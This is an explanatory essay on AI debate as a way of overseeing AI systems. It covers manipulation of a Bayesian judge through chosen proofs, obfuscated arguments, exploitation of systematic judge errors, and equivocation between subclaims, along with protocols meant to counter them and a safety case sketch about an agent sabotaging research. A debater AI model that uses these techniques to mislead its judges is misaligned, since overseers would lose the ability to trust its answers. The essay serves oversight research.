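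When the judge cannot tell how many interpretations a debater tried, it can ask for an interpretation before the debater sees the log, and it should insist on only one. Aina, in *Tailored Stories*, studies persuaders who don't know what their audience will observe but can supply several interpretations in advance, so the audience may adopt different ones for different observations.

### A prover who never says anything false

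A prover can manipulate a judge using only valid proofs. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (Demski, 2016) shows that a prover can drive a Bayesian reasoner's credence in an undecided claim up and down without end by choosing which theorems to reveal.

Suppose the judge gives X a probability of 0.4. Let Y be the claim that the server's job queue never holds more than 512 jobs. Y follows from the code, but the judge has not worked this out and gives Y a probability of 1/2 whether or not X is true.

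1. The prover proves "if X then Y". This rules out the case where X is true and Y is false, which had a probability of 0.2.
2. Of the remaining 0.8, X has 0.2. The judge's credence in X falls to 0.25.
3. "If not-X then Y" is also a theorem, because Y is true either way. A proof of it would rule out another 0.3 and return the credence to 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The prover does not mention it.

To lower the judge's credence in X further, the prover finds another theorem that the judge considers no more likely than not, given X. Each such theorem at least halves the odds of X, so the credence falls from 0.25 to at most 0.14, then to at most 0.08. To raise it again, the prover uses theorems of the form "if not-X then Y".

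The version of the result that covers this case, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, makes three assumptions about the reasoner:

- A computer program can calculate its credences.
- Its credences respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not".
- It does not give any theorem a credence of 0.

The prover never runs out of suitable theorems. If the reasoner gave every theorem a credence above 1/2 given X, it would give every refutable claim a credence below 1/2. Its credences would then separate the theorems from the refutable claims, which no program can do for all of mathematics. Demski proves a similar result for a reasoner that updates on "Y is provable" instead of Y.

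In a milder, real case, a mathematician may start to doubt the axiom of choice after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can divide a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size.

Demski considered whether a reasoner could resist every prover that has less computing power than it does, but thought this was unlikely. Even if it were possible, it would not help most debate judges, because debaters are usually more capable than the judge. An opposing debater would help if it supplied the missing theorem in step 3, but it would have to find the proof first.

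A reasoner can also do this to itself. In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski explains that the manipulative prover stands for any bad order of proofs, including one the reasoner's own search produces. A judge that works out the awkward consequences of X but never those of not-X will lower its credence in X even when no one is manipulating it.

### A reasoner with limits on its credence

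*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that resists this manipulation. The reasoner imagines a process that reveals sentences one at a time, drawing each at random from a fixed distribution that gives every sentence some chance. The process skips any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The reasoner's credence in a sentence is the probability that the process will eventually reveal it.

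When someone proves a sentence, the reasoner updates on that sentence having appeared at that point in the sequence. However many misleading theorems it has seen, the next sentence could still be X or not-X. If each has a 0.05 chance of being drawn, the credence in X must stay between 0.05 and 0.95 until the proofs settle whether X is true. Demski also shows that the credences converge to a limit that depends only on which sentences the prover eventually reveals, not on their order.

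The protection is weak for most claims. The chances of all sentences add up to 1, so fewer than 20 sentences can have a chance of 0.05 or more. According to a comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, for any fixed margin, however small, a prover can still push all but finitely many sentences back and forth across nearly the whole range.

The reasoner also never learns that the prover is selecting theorems. After a long run of theorems that all count against X, it still expects the next one to be a random draw. It can update without knowing how skilled the prover is, but it cannot use that information when it is available. A debate judge would want to notice the pattern and discount the next theorem in advance.

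### Why a full treatment is out of reach

A judge that learned each speaker's habits would seem to be the obvious improvement. Demski (2020), in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, argues that no computable Bayesian can do this in full generality. The argument makes three assumptions about a listener:

- It gives some probability to the speaker working through any list of statements that a program could generate.
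- It believes that the speaker is honest, so its credence in a statement is 1 given that the speaker makes it.
- Its credences in a statement and in the negation of that statement never add up to more than 1.

Demski then sketches a proof that no program could calculate this listener's credences.

1. Suppose the speaker is listing the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The listener gave this some probability at the start, and after enough theorems its credence that the speaker will list them all rises above 1/2.
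2. It must now give every theorem a probability above 1/2 of appearing eventually. Since it trusts the speaker, its credence in every theorem must be above 1/2 too.
3. By the third assumption, its credence in every refutable statement is below 1/2. Its credences therefore separate theorems from refutable statements, which no program can do.

The difficulty remains even if the listener can easily predict the speaker's next statement, because it can't work out everything that its beliefs about the speaker imply. Demski concludes that Eisenstat's prior avoids the problem only by being "dumb", because a listener using that prior never looks for hidden patterns in what the speaker says.

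One commenter attributed the problem to the assumption that the speaker will be honest in everything they ever say. Another thought the result had little to do with selected evidence, since the hard part is knowing all the speaker's future statements. Demski partly agreed, and said that as a research result it would be better framed as a limit on improving Eisenstat's prior. He also called the usual method of updating on the speaker's choice "quite practically compelling", and had no realistic example where it fails.

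Despite this result, a judge should still be willing to estimate how often a debater could find a convincing argument for a false claim, because doing so does not require predicting everything the debater would ever say. The estimate may be badly wrong if the judge cannot tell how able the debater is. The first commenter suggested replacing the assumption of full honesty with a weaker one, such as that whatever the speaker says within the next thousand steps is true. That would cover most debates, which end after a fixed number of statements.

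## What winning a debate tells the judge

An opponent has a reason to look for any flaw the first debater would rather hide. The debate game that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 relies on this incentive to reduce a question the judge cannot answer to one small step it can check. How much the judge learns from that step depends on how likely the opponent was to find a flaw if there was one.

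### From a thousand numbers to one

Irving and colleagues use counting primes as one example. In a small version, Alice says there are 173 primes below 1,024, and Bob disagrees. The judge can test whether one number is prime but doesn't have time to test them all.

1. Alice must say how many of her primes are below 512 and how many are not. The true counts are 97 and 75, which add up to 172, so at least one of her figures is wrong.
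2. Bob points to a half that he says is wrong, and Alice must split that half in the same way.
3. After ten rounds they reach a single number, such as 1,001, which Alice counts as prime. The judge finds that it is 7 × 11 × 13 and rules for Bob.

If Alice had said 172 and split every range correctly, Bob could not have won. Doubling the range adds only one round to the debate, but it doubles the work of testing every number.

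The full reason for an answer is a tree of every possible point and counterpoint, and a debate follows a single path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate individual moves can still get a good idea of which of two professionals is stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

The game has stricter rules than ordinary argument so that the debate follows a single path. A debater loses if they switch to a new argument or if their opponent exposes a single flaw, however good their other points were. The verdict can therefore differ from what the judge should believe. If Alice gives two independent reasons to suspect the timing bug and Bob refutes one, Bob wins, but the other reason is still evidence for the bug.

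### What perfect play guarantees

Irving and colleagues' theorem replaces the human judge with a computer program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a program can answer the questions in a class called P. If one debater gives it a solution to check, the program can settle the questions in a larger class, NP. With two opposed debaters and enough rounds, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes finding perfect moves in Go when the number of turns is limited.

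The proof is short because every PSPACE problem can be written as a game. The answer is yes exactly when Alice has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second move, and so on until the judge accepts. So if both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes.

Perfect play may require unlimited computing power, and the judge in the theorem is an error-free program chosen to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only".

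A judge who knew that both debaters were playing perfectly could move to a credence of 1 in the winning side. A bounded judge needs the probability that the true side wins when the debaters play less well, which the theorem does not give. Irving and colleagues hoped that nearly perfect debaters would miss some arguments without trying to mislead, but admitted that this hope was "far from a solid argument". *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that a stronger debater may win even from a position that favours the weaker one, and that a losing debater may deliberately complicate the debate to improve its chances.

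### One sound step out of 1,024

In the log-file case, suppose X, the claim that the bug entails the crashes, depends on 1,024 steps of a program's execution. Alice states that the server has crashed by the last step and describes its condition after step 512. Bob says which half contains a mistake, and Alice describes the server's condition at the midpoint of that half. After ten rounds, the judge inspects the one remaining step and finds it sound.

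If X is true and Alice has described the execution correctly, the judge was certain to find a sound step. If X is false, at least one step must be unsound, whatever Alice says about the midpoints. Suppose that in this case Bob would lead the judge to an unsound step with probability 0.9. The judge would then find a sound step with probability 0.1, so finding one has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.1, or 10, in favor of X. This raises the odds on X from 2:3 to 20:3, and the judge's credence from 0.4 to about 0.87.

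| Chance that Bob reaches a flaw if X is false | Likelihood ratio | New credence in X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.985 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 0.35 | 1.5 | 0.51 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 1.001 | 0.40 |

The judge reads an equally sound step in every row. In the last row, Bob chooses halves at random and only one step is unsound, so the judge learns almost nothing.

If only one step is unsound, a single wrong choice leads away from it for good, so Bob needs to be very reliable in each round. If he picks the correct half 90% of the time, he will reach the flaw in only 35% of debates. To reach it in 90% of debates, he must pick correctly about 99% of the time.

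The judge's carelessness matters less, as long as its mistakes are random. If Bob's figure is 0.9 and the judge overlooks 5% of unsound steps, its credence should be 0.82 instead of 0.87. Doubts about Bob's motives should lower the judge's credence more. If there is a 20% chance that Bob is not trying and chooses at random, the credence should be 0.70.

Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both debaters, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. This makes the contest fairer, but both copies could still be good at hiding flaws and bad at finding them. A tester can measure Bob's ability more directly by planting flaws in arguments and counting how often he finds them, though planted flaws may be easier to find than those a strong debater would choose.

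### Less work for the honest side

In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater may need an enormous amount of computing power. If the numbers in the range had 300 digits, Alice could not count the primes, and Bob could not tell which of her figures was wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed this with doubly-efficient debate, which limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If a computation takes T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For 1,024 steps this is about 10,000, ignoring a constant factor. The computation can involve any number of human judgements, but the judge has to supply only a fixed number of them, however long the computation is. For example, a human rater checking a legal contract drafted by an AI model might read a few sentences, and would not have to read more for a longer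 contract.

Human judgements vary, which creates a further problem. Irving and colleagues noticed that when a process involves chance, a dishonest debater could choose the outcome of each chance event to suit its case. Each outcome would look plausible on its own, but together they would be extremely unlikely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol prevents this.

1. Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes to the next question.
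2. Alice and Bob each supply a number between 0 and 1, without knowing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part, which gives a random number that neither controls.
3. Alice records a yes if this number is no greater than her stated probability, and a no otherwise.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks that her probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to a sample of people and compares their answers with it.

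In one example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes a study because she estimates that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, she wins only when the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

With an honest debater on the correct side, a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. At those limits the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so one win raises the judge's credence from 0.4 to 0.5. Repeating the debate can raise it further, but getting from 0.4 to 0.88 would take six more wins than losses in independent debates. Debate also requires more human judgements if small changes in people's opinions can greatly change the final answer.

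Doubly-efficient debate gives the judge a better reason to think that Bob could find a flaw, because Bob no longer needs vastly more computing power than the task itself takes. It applies only to arguments that people could verify in full given enough time, so it does not cover every argument whose flaw is too hard to find. The theorem describes what an honest debater could do, and a trained model may do worse.

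Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run the debate without human judges after training, and trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. If Bob would object to 90% of false answers and to no true ones, his silence has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of the answer, the same as the sound step.

### Questioning separate copies

Dividing an argument into steps works only if Alice's words keep the same meaning throughout. Suppose she says that a job runs "at midnight". When Bob challenges the job schedule, she says she meant midnight on the server's clock. When he challenges her claim that the time matches the log, she says she meant midnight on the office clock. Each step is sound under one of these meanings, but no single meaning makes both steps sound.

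Cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced in 2020, makes this harder. Bob can question separate copies of Alice that cannot communicate. If he asks one copy what "midnight" means without revealing which step he plans to attack, it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if Alice is a language model, Bob can simply ask the same model again with the earlier messages removed.

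Cross-examination also replaces the ten rounds of halving. Alice writes out all 1,024 steps, Bob names one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read.

Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits suggests how much a dishonest debater gains when it can change its answer. When the dishonest debater did not have to name a digit at the start, the honest debater's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% with six pixels, and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four. The experiment tested commitment to an answer and did not include questions to separate copies.

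Two copies of one model may tell the same lie without communicating, so their agreement does not show that their answer is true. Bob must still refute the lie.

### How little the judge needs to read

Human judges have limited time, so a debate is more practical if the judge can ignore most of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly.

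Suppose a computation uses 1,024 logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names a gate whose output he says is wrong, which takes 10 bits because 2^10 is 1,024. The judge reads those 10 bits and Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs, 13 bits in total. A computation with a million gates would need about 23.

The judge cannot do much better than this. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits from the input and debate combined. Choosing at random which bits to read lowers this minimum by at most about three bits, even if the judge may be wrong a third of the time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues also prove that, for essentially every problem that debate can settle in theory, the judge needs to read only a multiple of log n bits, where the multiple depends on the problem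 but not on n. They conclude that an input of a million bits requires about 20 queries, however complex the problem, but their method would use about 63 if checking the debate took n³ gates.

Reading one bit is much easier than making a human judgement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts the judgements themselves, treating each as a person's answer to a question.

A judge that has read only 13 bits still needs to know how likely Bob was to name a faulty gate. In this theory the debaters have unlimited computing power, so he would always name one. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead develops single-prover protocols for computations that consult human judgement, which would remove the need for an opponent.

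### Learning from verdicts

Developers would use debate mainly to train models, and a model in training receives the judge's verdicts but not the right answers. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies what debaters can learn in this situation when they do not know in advance how the judge decides.

In one of their examples, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round. Alice chooses an answer and one of two arguments. If she uses the decisive argument, the judge picks the right answer whatever Bob says. If she uses the inconclusive one, the judge picks whichever answer Bob names. Alice picks her first approach at random and changes it only when she loses.

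If Bob always names Alice's answer, there is a 1/4 chance that she starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. She then wins every round with a wrong answer. Bob's strategy is optimal if he only wants to minimize his worst-case losses, because he loses whatever he does when he faces a right answer and a decisive argument.

Against this Bob, a right answer always wins the first round and a wrong one wins half the time, so a win doubles the odds that the answer is right. If Bob always names the opposite answer, a wrong answer never wins, so the verdict is conclusive. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose penalizing Bob only for losses he could have avoided. Alice's expected number of mistakes is then at most 1.5, however many rounds they play.

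In another example, opposing debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds even with this better objective, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore cooperative training. But their cooperating debaters both aim for the right answer, and a judge that could rely on this would need debate much less. Irving and colleagues had rejected rewarding both debaters for appearing honest, since the two could then agree on a consistent lie.

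When a judge gives wrong verdicts during training, the debaters can make more mistakes than the judge did. For one set of yes-or-no problems, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average if the judge is always right, however long training lasts. If the judge is wrong in an average of 100 out of 300 rounds, the debaters can be wrong in at least 150, which is no better than guessing. A learner that sees the answers themselves, some of them wrong, can do much better, because its error rate approaches the share of wrong answers. So a judge being right in 95% of training debates does not guarantee that the model will be right 95% of the time. These results are for specially constructed problems, and ordinary training may be less sensitive to the judge's mistakes.

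### Errors that debaters can aim for

The judge in the log-file case could safely overlook 5% of unsound steps because its mistakes were random. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) predicts that random errors will average out during training. It treats systematic errors, which the judge repeats whenever it meets the same kind of step, as a greater concern. Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can exploit systematic errors by steering the argument towards the kinds of steps the judge gets wrong.

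Suppose the judge always accepts a certain kind of unsound step, and Alice builds an argument for a false X whose only flaw is a step of that kind. Bob points out the flaw, but the judge still accepts the step, so Alice wins however skilful Bob is. A false claim defended this way passes as reliably as a true one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the win is no evidence for X. A judge unaware of its weakness will still raise its credence to 0.87. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that Alice could have found and used such a weakness, it should raise its credence only to 0.64. If the judge instead always rejected a certain kind of sound step, Bob could defeat a true claim.

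*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes a partial defence. It assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a small share of questions, say 1%, but that nobody knows which. Bob may choose up to 1% of the questions and replace the judge's answers with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size.

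A win under this rule is stronger evidence, but true claims lose more often. If Alice's case is a single chain of 1,024 steps and each counts equally towards the 1%, Bob can break it by replacing one answer, so she would need several independent routes to her conclusion. A commenter on the post raised a similar problem, that all the judgements relevant to a narrow question might fall within Bob's 1%.

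It is also unclear which questions the 1% should refer to. A judge that is wrong about 1% of the questions people ordinarily ask may be wrong about most of the questions trained debaters put to it, because the debaters have learned to look for its mistakes. Developers can record the questions that arise in debates, but they still need a way to find out how often the judge answers them correctly. UK AISI suggests comparing the judge's answers with those of expert teams who have much more time.

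### When a jury helps

Voudouris proposes having a jury of people judge each debate. This works well if the jurors make different mistakes. The table shows how often a majority would be wrong about a step.

| Each juror's errors | One juror | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, independent | 10% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 10%, always on the same steps | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% on a step that exploits a shared bias, otherwise independent | 60% | 65% | 71% |

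In the last row, adding jurors makes the verdict worse.

AI judges may be especially likely to share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that AI judges' errors are correlated, so a panel of nine provides about as much independent information as two judges would. Established ways of combining their votes did not remove the problem.

Developers should therefore choose jurors whose mistakes overlap least, and measure that overlap on steps that trained debaters have chosen. Carro and colleagues note that their debaters argued for assigned statements, so their results describe how judges perform on average, not how they would perform against the false claims that are easiest to defend.

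## Long arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The judge learns little from a win for Alice unless Bob would probably have exposed a false argument. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI was testing ways for non-experts to get correct answers from experts (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*). *Debate update*, published by Barnes and Christiano in December 2020, reported a problem the team had been unable to fix. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal mistake that the honest debater could not locate.

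In the obfuscated arguments problem, both debaters know that an argument's conclusion is wrong. Only a few of its steps are faulty, but neither debater knows which ones, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

### Physics questions and their argument trees

The debaters argued about physics puzzles that have clear answers but confuse most people. To qualify, judges had to correctly answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected careful readers who were unlikely to solve the puzzles themselves.

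Debaters defended an answer by repeatedly splitting it into smaller questions, which formed a tree. Barnes and Christiano published trees for wrong answers about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, the honest debater could not tell which half of the tree contained the mistake. Cross-examination did not help, because a dishonest debater can commit to every detail in advance when nobody knows which one is wrong.

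Trees for correct answers looked much the same. One had about 30 points, with less than half of the tree written out. The two debaters' estimates for each of its final claims differed by at most four percentage points (100% against 96%), so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano gave examples but no success rates, and nobody had systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving wrote that later experiments had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem. It is therefore unclear how often the problem would arise in debates between trained models.

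A recipe from formal logic shows why such arguments are easy to build. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim G. She picks a statement B that neither debater can settle, and replaces G with two claims:

- If B is true, then G is true.
- If the claim above is true, then G is true.

Together these imply G. Since G is false, exactly one of them is false. It is the upper one if B is true and the lower one if B is false, so nobody can tell which without settling B. Alice then splits both claims the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

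In a debate about physics, the claims also have to sound relevant. Barnes and Christiano suggest that a dishonest debater would choose claims that are probably true if the chosen answer is right, and about as likely to be true as false if it is wrong.

### Two tempting rules

Suppose, as before, that Alice's argument that the bug entails the crashes (X) has 1,024 steps, and that exactly one of them is unsound if X is false. If Bob can only guess which step to check, finding that step sound gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.001 in favor of X.

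The ratio rises slowly as the judge reads more steps. If the judge reads k different steps chosen at random and finds them all sound, the ratio is 1,024 / (1,024 − k). The judge must read 512 steps to reach a ratio of 2, which raises its credence to 0.57, and 922 steps to reach a ratio of 10. Bob's insistence that there is a flaw somewhere doesn't help the judge, because a dishonest Bob would say the same about a sound argument.

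A judge should not believe an argument just because the opponent fails to show a flaw. Suppose the judge hears 100 long arguments, 40 for true claims and 60 for false ones, and nobody finds a flaw in any of them. If the judge accepts them all, 60 of the judge's conclusions will be wrong. Using this rule in training would also reward models for producing arguments that nobody can check.

A judge who instead distrusts every long argument rejects all 40 true claims. Any opponent could defeat a true claim by saying that its argument is so long that it must contain a mistake. Barnes and Christiano expect many important claims to need long arguments, because experts often rely on concepts and intuitions that come from experience, and they have to replace each of these with explicit steps to convince a layperson.

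An argument's length can still be weak evidence against its claim. If debaters use long arguments for half of true claims and for all false ones, a long argument halves the odds on X, and the judge's credence falls from 0.4 to 0.25. This justifies some distrust of X, but not outright rejection.

An argument's length matters less than how easily someone could find a flaw in it. Barnes and Christiano compare two arguments about RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. The honest debater runs a fast test showing that the number is not prime, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number N and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below N and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but finding out which would reveal something about the secret factors.

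A skilled mathematician would probably notice a mistake in the proof that the test works, so failing to find one is good evidence that the proof is correct. Nobody would expect the same mathematician to find the number's factors, so failing to find them is almost no evidence that the number is prime. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard. In the physics debates, the honest debater may know that an argument is suspicious only from having seen many similar problems, and may be unable to convey that to the judge.

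A judge can also trust a long argument that fails only if many of its steps are wrong. Suppose X could be false only if at least a quarter of the 1,024 steps were unsound. Checking eight steps at random and finding them all sound would then give a likelihood ratio of about 10 in favor of X. If a single unsound step could make X false, the judge would have to check 922 steps to get the same ratio.

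### A debate about probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then has to find a mistake in his estimates.

1. Alice states her answer, here that X is true, and Bob gives X a probability. Alice earns a small reward, which on average is larger the more probability Bob gives her answer.
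2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. She splits the claim into a few subclaims.
4. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
5. These probabilities imply a new probability for the claim. On average, Alice gains the difference between this and Bob's earlier figure if she named the direction of his error correctly, and loses it if she named the wrong direction.
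6. Alice picks one subclaim, and they return to step 2. The stakes rise with every round. In the last round, the judge's verdict on the remaining claim replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose X is false because one of the 1,024 steps in the argument for it is unsound, and neither debater can find that step. Bob gives X a probability of 0. Alice splits the argument into four blocks of 256 steps. Bob says that exactly one block is unsound and that each is equally likely to be unsound, so each block has a 0.75 chance of being sound. This is consistent with his probability of 0 for X, so Alice gains nothing by splitting the argument.

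She picks a block and splits it into four again. After five rounds of splitting, they reach a single step, which Bob says is sound with probability 1,023/1,024. If Alice says this is too low, she will almost certainly be right and gain 1/1,024 of the final stake. But she doesn't know where the flaw she hid from Bob is, so she also has a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing 1,023/1,024 of the stake. Her average gain is therefore zero.

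Now suppose X is true and every step is sound, but Bob gives the same estimates. An honest Alice knows that the last step is sound and gains 1/1,024 for certain. Bob does only slightly worse than if he had given X a probability of 1. If honest play earns Alice so little, developers might need about a thousand debates to see any useful signal, roughly one for every step of the argument.

### Stable and fragile arguments

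The protocol works better when a conclusion does not depend on every subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this as a stability condition. Suppose each subclaim, taken alone, differs from its true value with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are correlated.

Their example of a stable argument is a claim that most published studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Here ρ is 4, so if each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

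Alice's 1,024-step argument is fragile because it fails if any step is unsound. Splitting it into all its steps at once gives a ρ of 1,024, so each step could have less than a 0.1% chance of being unsound even if the whole argument was certain to fail. Splitting it into four parts at a time lowers ρ to 4 in each round, but over five rounds these factors multiply to 4^5, which is again 1,024.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the protocol. First, if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can secure a minimum average reward whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can prevent her false answers from increasing her average reward over many questions. The second result does not require stability, so an honest Alice may lose her reward if her argument is fragile, but fragility does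 not let a dishonest Alice gain on average against such a Bob.

The extra computing the proof allows Bob grows roughly eightfold with each additional subclaim in a round, so Alice can split each claim into only a few parts. The 2025 version of the theorem also contained an error. Three researchers who later joined the project found it and corrected the definition of stability in a 2026 revision.

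Beth Barnes admired the mathematics in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. She had always thought the problem was how to accept good long arguments while rejecting bad ones that look the same. She also objected that the original stability condition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but they require a lot of computation.

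Barnes seems right about this. Under the protocol, the judge distrusts fragile arguments instead of long ones, which is a large improvement, but still rejects some true claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean and use debate for the rest. That would not help with long, fragile arguments that depend on human judgement at every step, as the physics arguments did.

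An honest Alice needs only one stable argument for her claim, even if many others are fragile, and she may be able to choose one. To support a large change to a program, for example, she could provide enough tests to show that the program probably works, even if Bob doubts each test individually.

### Bob's estimates as credences

Bob assigns a credence of 0.75 to each block of Alice's argument, just as a bounded reasoner might assign 0.1 to a remote digit of pi having a given value. His credence is reasonable because Alice, whose abilities are similar to his, cannot predict which blocks deserve a higher or lower one. Her role is similar to that of the traders in logical induction, who profit from predictable errors in prices.

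Bob's credences must also be consistent with each other. If he treated the four blocks as independent, their probabilities of 0.75 would imply a probability of 0.75^4, or about 0.32, that all four are sound. That conflicts with his probability of 0 for X, and Alice could gain by saying that the 0 was too low. Barnes and Christiano had met this problem in the human debates, where an honest debater might need a way to say that two claims were each 50% likely but could not both be true.

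Logical induction guarantees good prices only in the long run. The theorem about Bob covers debates of a fixed length, but it requires only that the particular Alice he faces cannot exploit his estimates on average. Those estimates may still be badly wrong on some questions.

The theorem also shows that good estimates exist without showing how to find them. In the proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting his estimates wherever Alice could exploit them. Each correction uses the right answers, which nobody has in practice. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise them to update Bob several times for each update to Alice.

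As in the original debate game, all this assumes that Alice is not a much stronger model than Bob.

### Checking a claim at random

In 2026 *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* introduced a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments.

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
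3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues on that subclaim.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge checks the one claim that remains.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and that a majority would be enough. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking a random paper from the 66 will therefore reveal a mistake at least about 26% of the time. If she says only 50 of the 99 support it, a mistake about a single paper could overturn the claim, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

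In general, Bob exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of times Alice splits a claim. If the judge makes no mistakes about the final claims, it can turn this bound into a likelihood ratio. The table shows how many repetitions the judge needs, each with new random choices, to reach a ratio of 10, which would raise its credence from 0.4 to 0.87.

| Alice's argument | Chance that one run exposes a false answer, at least | Runs without a flaw for a ratio of 10 |
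|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 0.26 | 8 |
| Three levels, with nine supporting points for each claim, of which any five are enough | 0.17 | 13 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 0.02 | 114 |
| Five levels, with four subclaims for each claim, all of them needed | 0.001 | 2,357 |

The argument in the second row has 729 final claims, and the judge reads at most 13 of them. For the last two rows, the judge would do better to check every paper or every step.

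The new protocol makes the judge's task easier because the figures in the middle column hold for each question separately, however Alice plays. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee is an average over many questions, and Bob's best estimates depend on Alice's strategy. In the new protocol, Bob follows the same procedure whatever she does. He has to understand how her argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which parts are false. A judge that can do the same calculation could make the random choices itself.

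*How to Avoid Debate* uses the same idea with only one prover, for tasks whose result stays correct even if a small share of the human answers are wrong. It also suggests making tasks more tolerant of wrong answers by asking each question in different wordings or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. This works only if the answers do not all share the same mistake.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do much better if it can ask for human judgements but cannot examine how people make them. To check an argument with sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, such a protocol needs a number of judgements proportional to ρ^d. A judge therefore cannot use only a few judgements to verify a chain of 1,024 human judgements in which every one matters. A better method would have to use something about how people make the judgements, or perhaps exploit the limits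 on Alice's computing power.

### A safety case with a blank box

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, shows what developers would need from this work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. The sketch imagines an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by producing false results. After training the agent through debate, the company would have to defend four claims:

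- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- An agent that plays well gives wrong answers to only a small share of questions.
- Continued training keeps that share small while the agent is in use.
- The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

Obfuscated arguments weaken the case that an agent that plays debate well will answer correctly. To support that case, the sketch compares debate with an ideal process in which people judge every possible line of argument and counterargument. This process would be too much work to run. It would eventually reach the hidden flaw, but a debate might miss it and reward the agent for a false answer.

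The Institute's researchers planned to close this gap with prover-estimator debate, which they had not yet published. The protocol only approximates the ideal process, so they also had to show that small errors in the inputs would not change the result. They did not know how to support this stability claim and left the box for its evidence blank. They also noted that, unlike cross-examination, the protocol does not protect against a debater who uses a word in different senses in different subclaims.

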